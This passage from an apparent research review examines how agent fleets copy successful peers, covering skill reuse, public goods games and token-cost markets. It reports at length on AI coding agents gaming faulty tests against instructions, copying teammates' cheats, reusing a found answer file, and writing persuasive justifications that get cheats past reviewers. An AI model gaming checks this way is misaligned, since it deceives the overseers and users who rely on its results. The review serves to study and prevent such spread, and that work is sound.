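These rates come from an unusually hard setting, since most systems have some information about which runs succeeded. But a login fleet has little such information until customers complain about stolen accounts.

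Labeling source runs as successes or failures can make the skills built from them much more effective. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, built skills from the same runs with and without these labels. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, one agent's success rate with skills built from three successes and two failures was 75 percent when the runs were labeled and 40 percent when they weren't. The labels made little difference when all the source runs had succeeded.

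Learning mainly from failures may not prepare agents for new tasks. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, lessons from failed runs often helped agents repair the tasks they came from but did little for new ones. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified as correct, agents did no better on new tasks than they did without lessons in four of five settings. Successful runs, which contain a complete working procedure, gave much larger gains on new tasks.

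Jiang and colleagues found something similar on the same command-line benchmark. An OpenAI coding agent succeeded on 59 percent of tasks without skills, 75 percent with skills from successful runs and 52 percent with skills from failed runs. Skills drawn from three successful runs and two failed ones gave the best result, 78 percent, although on another benchmark the agent did best with skills from successful runs alone. Failed runs seem most useful as a supplement to successful ones, which is how *When Not to Imitate* uses them.

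### Skills that carry over to new tasks

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that skills drawn from successful runs can apply well beyond the tasks they came from. Separate agents study many runs at once, and each proposes changes to a skill. The system then merges the proposals into one document, favoring lessons that recur across runs.

The resulting skills often worked for other models. A 35-billion-parameter model developed one skill on spreadsheet editing, and that skill raised a 122-billion-parameter model's success rate at answering questions about tables from 24 to 81 percent. Models from Google and OpenAI also did better with skills written by Qwen models. In tests on office documents, the system's revisions improved skills that Anthropic had written, and the gains carried over to separate sets of tasks. For slide editing, the success rate rose from 73 to 89 percent.

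These benefits are large, and a theory of harmful copying has to allow for them. But a skill that works across models also gives agents a reason to copy it from peers running a different model, so using several models in a fleet may not stop a shortcut from spreading.

Ni and colleagues revised an existing spreadsheet skill using only successful runs. With the revised skill, the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 18 percentage points on spreadsheets but fell from 75 to 64 percent on questions about tables, a loss that the spreadsheet results alone would not have shown. When the system also used failed runs, the model improved on both. The smaller model improved on both kinds of task even with the success-only skill, so a skill's effect can depend on which model uses it.

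A fleet could still be right to adopt the success-only skill. If all failures are equally serious, the gain on spreadsheets outweighs the loss on table questions unless table questions make up more than about 63 percent of the work. The skill fits the definition of a shortcut only if table questions are rare and failures on them are very serious, and the benchmark does not measure how serious failures are.

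The merging step could also lose lessons about rare tasks. Ni and colleagues instruct the system to prefer common patterns and drop one-off lessons, though it can put more specialized details in separate reference files. This keeps the skill short and probably helps it generalize. But a lesson from the only stolen-account ticket in a thousand would look like a one-off, so the system would keep it only if it identified the lesson as important despite its rarity.

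### Failures fixed and failures introduced

Overall success rates can hide changes in how agents fail. Jiang and colleagues compared 528 matched sets of runs. In each set, an agent attempted the same task under three conditions, without stored experience, with a record of past workflows, and with a skill. A language model classified each run.

| Outcome | Without stored experience | With a skill |
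|---|---|---|
| Success | 312 | 326 |
| Error in execution or checking | 197 | 124 |
| Misused guidance or reached an outside limit | 19 | 78 |

The skills mostly helped agents follow a reliable sequence of steps, and only rarely supplied missing facts. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3 to 0.2 percent of runs. But agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10 percent of runs, sometimes because they followed it mechanically when its assumptions no longer held.

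The skills removed 73 failures of the first kind and added 59 of the second, a net gain of 14 successes if all failures count equally. The gain would disappear if a failure of the second kind did about 1.24 times as much harm as one of the first. An agent that cannot set up its software usually stops without doing much damage, but one that confidently follows the wrong procedure may send a reset link to a thief. However, the second group also includes runs that ran out of time, and the benchmarks did not record how much damage any failure did.

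Retrieving the wrong skill was often harmless. The researchers gave agents libraries of different sizes, each containing the right skill for the task. As the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, the right skill's share of those the agents used fell from 30 to 3 percent, but the success rate rose slightly, from 36 to 39 percent. Agents often consulted several skills, and related ones could still provide useful steps. The trap in *When Not to Imitate* arises in cases chosen because the similar skill does not apply, and such cases may be a small part of ordinary work.

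### From one agent to a fleet

These experiments support one assumption of the copying models, that agents apply a successful method to tasks where it has never worked. Stating the method's limits reduces this but doesn't reliably prevent it. Most of the experiments follow a single agent that reuses stored experience, so they don't test whether a fleet would converge on the method. Zhao and colleagues ran one agent through up to 800 tasks, and Wang and colleagues updated an agent's memory over ten rounds. Ni and colleagues passed skills between models, but transferred each skill only once. Liang and colleagues leave memory shared by several users to future work.

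None of these studies lets many agents choose repeatedly among their siblings' rules, so none can show whether a careful alternative would disappear. A direct test would start a fleet with both the shortcut and the careful rule, then record the share of agents using each and the average payoff in every round. It would also need to vary how often the rare task occurs and how much a failure reduces the payoff. If agents read the limits of a skill and switch methods when a task requires it, the fleet might instead settle on a conditional rule that works for both common and rare tasks.

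## The spread of accepted shortcuts among coding agents

Coding agents that work in a team can often read one another's code and see whether it passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents such a record in 17 preregistered experiments and measured how often they copied a teammate's cheat. These experiments are closer to the case of a group of agents copying successful peers than the work on stored skills, which mostly followed one agent at a time. They also involve a different kind of failure, because the cheat earns a good score on the same task it gets wrong.

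### A test that correct code cannot pass

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid measured it with programming problems from a benchmark that also appeared in the memory-trap experiments. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced the benchmark in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). In each problem, one visible test expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheats if it violates these instructions by submitting code that passes the faulty test, while an honest agent submits correct code that fails or reports the fault.

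Agents could run the visible tests before submitting. In the team experiments, they could also open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so honest code always got the "rejected" label.

The experiments covered 20,111 agents from six frontier models, with each agent counted once per round. About four-fifths of that total comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

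### How one cheat became many

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so there was nobody to copy. Vaid found that the difference was caused by a single sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

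Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This difference may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the record each agent saw came from its live teammates. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents and their teammates will tend to cheat on the same ones. A later experiment avoided this by giving agents a prepared record and varying only the number of accepted cheats in it.

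| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and the first example accounts for most of it. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version, so the agents were picking up a way of dealing with the faulty test rather than just pasting code. Of 84 agents, 48 copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 copied one that the experimenters had written.

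### What labels and warnings change

An agent that followed imitate-if-better would copy an accepted cheat and ignore a rejected one, since a rejected cheat scores no better than honest code. Labels did have a large effect. Agents copied a cheat labeled accepted 96 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 68 percent when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate.

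But 68 percent is still most of the agents, and most also copied a cheat that the record had labeled rejected from the start. Even when a reviewer catches nearly every cheat, the rejected code can still give the next agent a working example. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided on the label. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats cheated too.

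Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent in Luna.

Warnings from honest teammates had the strongest effect if they came early and in the right place. When the cheat had no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, and 18 did after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. A second warning reduced cheating further. In a record with six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two.

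After the system had accepted the cheat, the same kind of warning mostly failed to stop agents from cheating. Among warned agents, 82 percent cheated when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the record had no label. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

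In the copying models, agents see a peer's rule and score but never receive a warning to distrust the score. A real fleet has warnings as an extra protection, but in these experiments an official label usually overrode them.

### Permission or a working method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the acceptance of a shortcut as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates. Or agents whose correct code keeps failing may learn from the record how to write code that passes.

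The acceptance sentence led agents to cheat even when they had no example to copy, which is good evidence that they took acceptance as permission. Agents also often cited the acceptance when they explained their choice. In the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid looked for an internal signal of being allowed to cheat, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having been told that cheating was permitted. The signal averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds little to the evidence for permission.

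Vaid also cites evidence that the treatment of peers affects whether agents obey rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under an environmental regulation. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the cheapest uncertified ones. When the agents learned that a peer company had been fined, compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8 to 92 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. This supports the idea that agents respond to what happens to others, but learning that a peer was punished affected them more reliably than learning that one got away with it.

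Agents may have copied rejected cheats because the cheats worked, whereas permission cannot explain the copying. The agents had a tool for running the visible tests, so they could confirm that a cheat passed them, regardless of its label. Removing the label therefore left some evidence of success.

Seeing others fail was also enough to lead some agents to cheat. When the record showed only six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, with no cheating or accepted submissions, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Zhong and colleagues found a related effect in single agents. Allowing repeated submissions, with feedback on failures, raised the average cheating rate on one set of problems from 33 to 38 percent.

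### Does the cheating last?

Cheating could soon disappear from a fleet if agents cheated only while an example was in front of them. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. The behavior had become a rule in the sense used here, because agents applied it to a task where they had seen nobody succeed by cheating.

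The rule did not carry over to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's written notes. Of the fresh agents, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32 percent if it had not, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. By contrast, notes in the memory-trap experiments carried a habit into new sessions very effectively. Those notes often recorded a user's standing instruction to stop asking, which gave the agent in the next session something definite to follow.

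Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also found that cheating recurs while an agent keeps its memory. They had models play ten word-guessing games in a row, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. Three of five models looked it up at some point, and once a model had done so, it almost always did so again. Finding the file took exploration, often over several games, but reusing it took none. An agent that retains its conversation therefore keeps its knowledge of the file as well as any willingness to cheat.

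Vaid's largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw six neighbors' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents never did. On the first problem, with the honest agents silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after the same number of rounds.

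On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Each agent worked on only one problem, so this was not another test of carry-over. Judging by the counts, the figure covers four of the networks over four rounds. These networks also had a planted cheater, whose example reached its neighbors every round. With the same model and the same kind of network, a cheat spread on one problem but not at all on the other, so the evidence for spread through large networks comes from a single problem.

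These networks could not have locked in to either rule, because a quarter of the agents could never start cheating and one could never stop. Four rounds are also too few to show where the share of agents that cheat would have settled. The handover result suggests that the cheat persists mainly in the shared record and in ongoing conversations. If so, a company could restore most of its agents' honesty by clearing both, without retraining any model. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread.

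### Cheats that travel between tasks

In Vaid's records, agents saw a teammate's answer to the same problem they were solving. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, mostly showed agents solutions to other problems. This is a stricter test of whether a rule can spread, because an agent that copied a cheat had to work out how to apply it to a new problem.

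The researchers first produced agents that cheat by training small open models on documents about how testing software works, then rewarding them for passing tests that a program could pass without solving the task. They showed passing solutions from two of these models to agents based on fourteen other models. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

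In the shared-memory condition, a source and an ordinary agent attempted the same new task in each of 12 rounds. Both agents' code and test results then went into a memory that the ordinary agent could consult in later rounds. The table compares this condition with two others, all with the source whose cheats spread more easily. In the second column, agents saw three passing solutions from the source. In the last column, they saw the same kind of examples but could retry with feedback, and the percentages cover only tasks where their first attempt failed.

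| Model | Three examples | Shared memory | Retries after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 11.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 14.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 4.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 14.5% |

In most of these models, shared memory spread the cheat less than direct examples did. One likely reason is that the memory also held the ordinary agent's own work, including honest solutions that had passed. Half of the fourteen models cheated in fewer than 1 percent of shared-memory submissions. However, one strong model cheated in 29 percent, which is high given that its cheating partner was a much smaller model.

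The source stayed in the team throughout the shared-memory condition, so Hu and colleagues used chains of agents to test what happens after it leaves. The first ordinary agent saw the source's passing solutions, the second saw the first agent's, and so on for six steps. Across all tasks, honest solutions that passed generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that the model solved honestly no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

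Their analysis gives the condition for growth when cheats are still rare. Suppose a share x of the passing solutions are cheats and each agent sees k of them. It then sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about k × x, and if it does, it produces a cheat of its own with probability θ. Agents who see none pass honestly with probability u. Among the solutions passed on to the next agent, the share of cheats is therefore about R × x, where

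R = k × θ / u.

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. When agents see five examples each and solve 80 percent of tasks honestly, cheating grows only if an agent that sees one cheat among its examples copies it more than 16 percent of the time. If agents solve only 30 percent of tasks honestly, the threshold falls to 6 percent. Cheating spreads less easily in a fleet of more capable agents because their honest successes crowd out the cheats.

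Vaid's problems remove that protection because honest code never passes the faulty test. They also conflict with the formula's assumption that agents cheat only after seeing a cheat. If 4 percent of passing solutions in every round were newly invented cheats and R were 0.5, the share of cheats would stay at about 8 percent under the same approximation, with about half of them copied.

The cheats also changed as they passed along the chains. Later Gemini agents more often added comments justifying the cheat, and a judge model rated those comments as increasingly persuasive. When Hu and colleagues used the sixth agent in such a chain as the source in the shared-memory condition, the cheating rate was 61 percent in Qwen3-235B and 39 percent in Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 20 and 13 percent with the original source. The economic models assume that agents copy a rule exactly, but language-model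 agents can pass on a more attractive version than the one they received.

### Why the models differ

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied readily, while GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all unless its first attempt failed.

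Some of this probably comes from differences between model versions. Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7 when both saw the same kind of examples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, and says the company's alignment testing now includes impossible tasks. The announcement does not say whether the company also trained the model on such tasks.

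The instructions also differed. Vaid's forbade the cheat and offered a way to stop, whereas those that Hu and colleagues gave to the copying agents did not mention cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that, on one set of problems, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 percent of the time under loosely worded instructions. Under strict instructions, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. On a harder set, a formal option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Vaid's instructions should therefore have worked at least as well on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's, which makes the clean record of Opus 5.5 harder to attribute to wording.

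A model may also fail to copy a cheat because it cannot work out how. Hu and colleagues suggest this may explain the low rates in their study, and it probably applies to some of the small open models. It is an unlikely explanation for Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would follow the regulation. To find out whether its own agents would copy a teammate's cheat, a company would have to test them with their own instructions and the cheat in view.

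### A wrong score and a wrong weighting

In Urbano Arellano and Wang's model, an agent that copies a better result on a forgotten-password task is right that the result is better. The harm comes from the weighting, in which many small, real gains count for more than one large, equally real loss.

In Vaid's experiments, the score is wrong because the check accepts code that does the task incorrectly and rejects code that does it correctly. Copying would lead to the worse rule even if every task had a faulty test and there were no trade-off between kinds of task.

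Cheating on tests can spread through a fleet even if it helps only on rare problems, whereas the login shortcut had to win on the common task. Suppose that 10 percent of coding problems have a faulty test, and that some agents make the tests pass by any means while others write correct code and report faults. When the tests are sound, both kinds of agent write correct code and tie. When a test is faulty, only the cheating agents pass. Cheating therefore has a pairwise advantage of 0.1, and if each agent looks at one peer per round, it grows from 1 to 98 percent of the fleet in about 85 rounds. If only 1 percent of problems had a faulty test, cheating would still take over, but about ten times more slowly.

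Copying in proportion to the gap in scores would not help, because when the only scores are "pass" and "fail", every gap is the same size. Proportional imitation at its highest rate is then identical to imitate-if-better. Pass-or-fail scoring could save the careful login rule because a pass there meant that the right customer had regained access, whereas a pass on a faulty test means that the code is wrong.

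A wrong score can also mislead agents that assign and review work. Hu and colleagues found that several models, when choosing which agent should get a task, picked the cheating agent more often than an otherwise identical honest one, though the models themselves did not cheat. Separate reviewer agents blocked most cheats, but most of these reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed tests. The strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

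Fixing a wrong score requires a better check. Vaid proposes that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If those tests were correct, honest code would pass and the cheat would fail, so the cheat's advantage of 0.1 would become a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues found that a blunter measure, hiding all tests from the agents, reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at ordinary problems.

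Better checks would not help the login fleet in the running example, because its scores of 10 and −50 are already correct. Agents following imitate-if-better would still adopt the shortcut. A fleet can also have wrong scores on top of this fault, as when a ticket that helped a thief counts as a success until the customer complains. Correcting that score would let the agents see the loss, but they would still have to give it enough weight.

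## Language-model strategies copied for their payoffs

Copying can lower welfare even when the scores are correct and agents weight them properly, because an agent's payoff includes only what happens to that agent. If its rule harms others, the loss appears in their payoffs, and an agent that copies the rule has no reason to notice it.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of AI models that share an online service with limited capacity. Each can help its own user by sending as many requests as possible, but if they all do, the service gets worse for everyone. The researchers had language models write strategies for games with this structure, then simulated users who copied the strategies with higher payoffs.

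### Why the selfish player earns more

In the *public goods game*, each player starts a round with one point and either keeps or contributes it. The game doubles the contributed points and divides them equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing.

In a group of four, every contributed point therefore returns half a point to each player. If all four contribute, each ends the round with 2 points. If one player keeps its point, the other three contributions double to 6 and everyone receives 1.5. With the point it kept, the selfish player ends with 2.5. It has gained 0.5, each of the others has lost 0.5, and the group's total has fallen from 8 to 7. If all four keep their points, each ends with 1.

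For a group of n players, the gain to a player that keeps its point is

1 − 2/n,

and the loss to all the others together is

2 × (n − 1)/n.

In a group of 4, an agent that keeps a point instead of contributing it gains 0.5 points, and the others lose 1.5 in total. In a group of 64, it gains about 0.97 and the others lose about 1.97. The group as a whole loses one point in both cases, but the selfish agent gains almost twice as much in the larger group, because a contributor there gets back only 1/32 of a point from each point it contributes.

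Neither figure depends on what the other players do. The selfish strategy has the higher average payoff in every mixture of strategies, so proportional imitation, which kept the careful login rule in use, would spread the selfish strategy too. The game has no rare task or hidden loss. Players could record every result correctly and still end up with 1 point each instead of 2.

The login fleet doesn't have this problem because one agent's rule hardly affects another agent's payoff. If careful agents average 9 while working beside shortcut users, a fleet of only careful agents will also average 9. In the public goods game, the selfish player's payoff of 2.5 depends on its three neighbors contributing, so it loses that payoff once they copy it.

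An engineer could restore the better strategy by making every agent contribute again, but that would not help for long either. As soon as one agent kept its point, the others would have a higher-scoring peer to copy.

### How the simulated users copy

Willis and colleagues used three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for selfish and collective strategies, using four words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" for selfish and "altruistic" for collective. Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. A model turned each strategy into a program that chooses between two actions in every round.

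Besides the public goods game, the agents played two others:

- In the *collective risk* game, a disaster strikes unless at least half the group contributes. If the group averts it, everyone receives 2 points. Players that do not contribute keep an extra point whatever happens, so the group does best when exactly half contribute.
- In the *common pool* game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a forest. If everyone holds back, the stock recovers fully and each player earns 2 points a round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If everyone harvests intensively, each earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

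Each of 512 simulated users starts with a model and an attitude, and receives one of the matching strategies. The users play in random groups, then compare payoffs. A user copies another user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus its own, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strongly users respond to the gap. In the main setting, β is 1. A user then copies someone who is ahead by 0.5 with a probability of 62 percent, and someone who is behind by 0.5 with a probability of 38 percent. The difference between the two is about 24 percentage points, and for a gap of 1 it is about 46. The net movement toward the better-paid choice is thus nearly proportional to the gap, as Schlag recommends. With a very large β, the procedure would become imitate-if-better.

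Users in the simulation copy a model and a general instruction, such as "GPT, selfish", rather than a specific rule, so a user may receive a different program from the one that earned the payoff. The users therefore resemble customers choosing a product more than agents passing on a skill.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

The table shows the average final share of users with each combination. Welfare ranges from 0 percent for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 percent for the highest. In these runs, each user played 16 games before comparing payoffs. Willis and colleagues report nearly the same results from their main runs, in which each user played 4 games before comparing.

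| Model and attitude | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 12% | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 26% | 37% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Gemini, collective | 19% | 4% | 42% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini, selfish | 26% | 11% | 42% | 17% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT, collective | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
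| GPT, selfish | 8% | 33% | 2% | 66% | 79% | 31% |
| **Welfare reached** | 63% | 57% | 90% | 4% | 23% | 14% |

In groups of 64, between 80 and 91 percent of users end up with a selfish strategy, and welfare is low in all three games. In the public goods game, welfare is only 4 percent. This is also the share of moves in which agents contribute, because the average payoff rises from 1 to 2 as that share goes from 0 to 100 percent. Agents contribute this rarely although 10 percent of users have a collective strategy. Many collective strategies stop contributing when few others contribute. GPT's most typical one contributes at first but stops if less than half the group contributed in the previous round.

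The 23 percent welfare for collective risk is no better than the result if nobody in a group of 64 contributed and disaster struck every time, which would be about 24 percent. That case scores above zero because the scale starts from an even worse one, in which 31 players contribute without preventing the disaster.

Groups of 4 do much better, especially in the common pool game, where they reach 90 percent of the possible range even though nearly half of the users asked for selfish strategies. Gemini's selfish strategies are more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and they sustain the resource in small groups. When the researchers raised β to 4, these strategies spread to 87 percent of users and welfare rose to 94 percent. Copying by payoff can therefore favor a good outcome when the strategies that earn most also preserve the resource.

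In the public goods game, stronger copying reduced welfare. In groups of 64, welfare was 19 percent with β at 0.25 and 1 percent with β at 4. Raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β if nobody rescales the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the same formula in a model with four fixed strategies. As payoffs grow in that model, the strategy that never cooperates takes over almost completely.

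An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, used six models, some of them older, and a different procedure in which the 64 users with the highest payoffs kept their choices and the rest copied others in proportion to payoff. Welfare in groups of 64 was again low, between 5 and 20 percent. But Claude's selfish strategies, not GPT's, won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes, and welfare in groups of 4 was only 20 percent in that game. Large groups did poorly under both designs, but the winning model changed, so the table is weak evidence about any one developer's product.

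Some of the loss in the earlier version also came from poor coordination. GPT-5 Mini did very badly at the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies relied on players taking turns according to a schedule. The instructions had ruled this out, and the other players knew of no schedule. When a player missed a turn, these strategies stopped contributing as punishment.

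### Partners who can retaliate

The simulation leaves out several things that might protect cooperation. The strategies are fixed before play begins, so agents cannot talk to one another or reconsider. They have only two actions and play anonymously, learning how many others cooperated but not which ones. The models are small and run at low reasoning effort, and users can switch products without penalty.

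Anonymity probably matters a great deal. A contributor in the public goods game can stop contributing when others are selfish, but this also hurts those who still contribute. In a two-player game, a player can withhold cooperation from only the partner that cheated.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, and the attitudes with higher payoffs then spread through a population of 12. When all three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, less than the 33 percent expected by chance. Cooperative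 strategies took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style.

This protection is fragile. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one action in ten flipped at random, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. An accidental defection looks like a deliberate one, so agents can no longer reliably limit retaliation to deliberate defections. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension with Willis and colleagues' findings and leaves open whether population size or the copying method explains it. The number of players in each game is another plausible explanation.

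### Whom the free rider is compared with

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed programs with five language models that made a new decision each round. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. A fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

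Suppose p is 0.9 and five players contribute their fair share, while the sixth does the same until the last round, when it contributes nothing. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. The sixth player has 22 units left and the others have 20, but each has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping them, so their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2. The sixth player does better than the others at its table but far worse than players at a table where all six contribute their fair share, who keep 20 for certain.

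The outcome of copying depends on whom agents can copy. The researchers measured payoffs in real games between models and put them into a simulation of copying that used a sigmoid formula. When the whole population was a single table, copying favored Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 per round and then nothing in the last. At a risk level of p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents mixed at random across tables, copying at moderate and high risk favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its exact fair share almost every time. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

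A wider comparison helps here because a player that holds back can ruin its own result. It would not help in the public goods game, where the selfish player also earns more than contributors in fully cooperative groups. It would also not help much in a collective risk game with 64 players, since one contribution seldom decides whether half the group contributes. At low risk, copying favored Qwen in both populations. At higher risk, the winner could change under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models.

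### Harm to people outside the fleet

In these games, the victims are other agents, so the agents' average payoff falls, and an operator could in principle notice the drop. If the victims are customers, the agents' payoffs can rise while the service gets worse.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

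Across ten runs, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Answers got shorter because prompts that led to shorter answers survived more often. No agent shortened its answers deliberately, since the agents had no information about how the market rewarded them and received no feedback. Accuracy fell because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of the calculation. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founding prompt.

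When the researchers instead fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 percent. With random replacement and no payments, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 percent, so rewriting prompts did not by itself cause the collapse in the first market. Including the customer's loss in the payoff fixed the problem here, which was easy to do because arithmetic answers can be checked immediately.

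### Rewards for predicting well together

Agents can also harm the group by agreeing with it. Suppose a fleet votes on whether a login attempt is suspicious, and each agent can check only one of three signs. One sign is right 75 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, and their errors are independent. If a third of the agents check each sign, the majority is right 80.5 percent of the time. But an agent rewarded for its own accuracy does best by checking the most accurate sign. Once all agents copy that choice, the fleet is right only 75 percent of the time, and all its agents are wrong about the same login attempts.

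In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2016) studied this problem with up to 10,000 signs. When every correct prediction earned a fixed reward, copying led almost all agents to the most informative sign. Splitting a fixed reward among the agents that were right, roughly as prediction markets do, kept more signs in use, but 90 percent of the signs still received almost no attention. With 10,000 signs, the group was right about 65 percent of the time under this scheme, compared with about 80 percent if agents had spread out evenly. Rewarding agents only when they were right and most others were wrong brought accuracy close to 100 percent.

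Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, examine a related reward, which they call *feedback*:

payoff = own opinion × (true outcome − group's prediction).

If opinions, outcomes and predictions are all +1 or −1, the payoff is zero whenever the group is right. When the group is wrong, each agent gains if it was right and loses if it was wrong. In the login example, a fleet that checks only the first sign is wrong on 25 tickets in 100, and its agents lose on all 25. An agent that checks one of the other signs gains on 17.5 of those tickets and loses on 7.5, so others start to copy it.

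For problems in which the signs simply add up, the researchers show that copying under this reward reduces the group's error, weighted by the vote margin. The error falls at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across agents, so it keeps falling until all agents earn the same.

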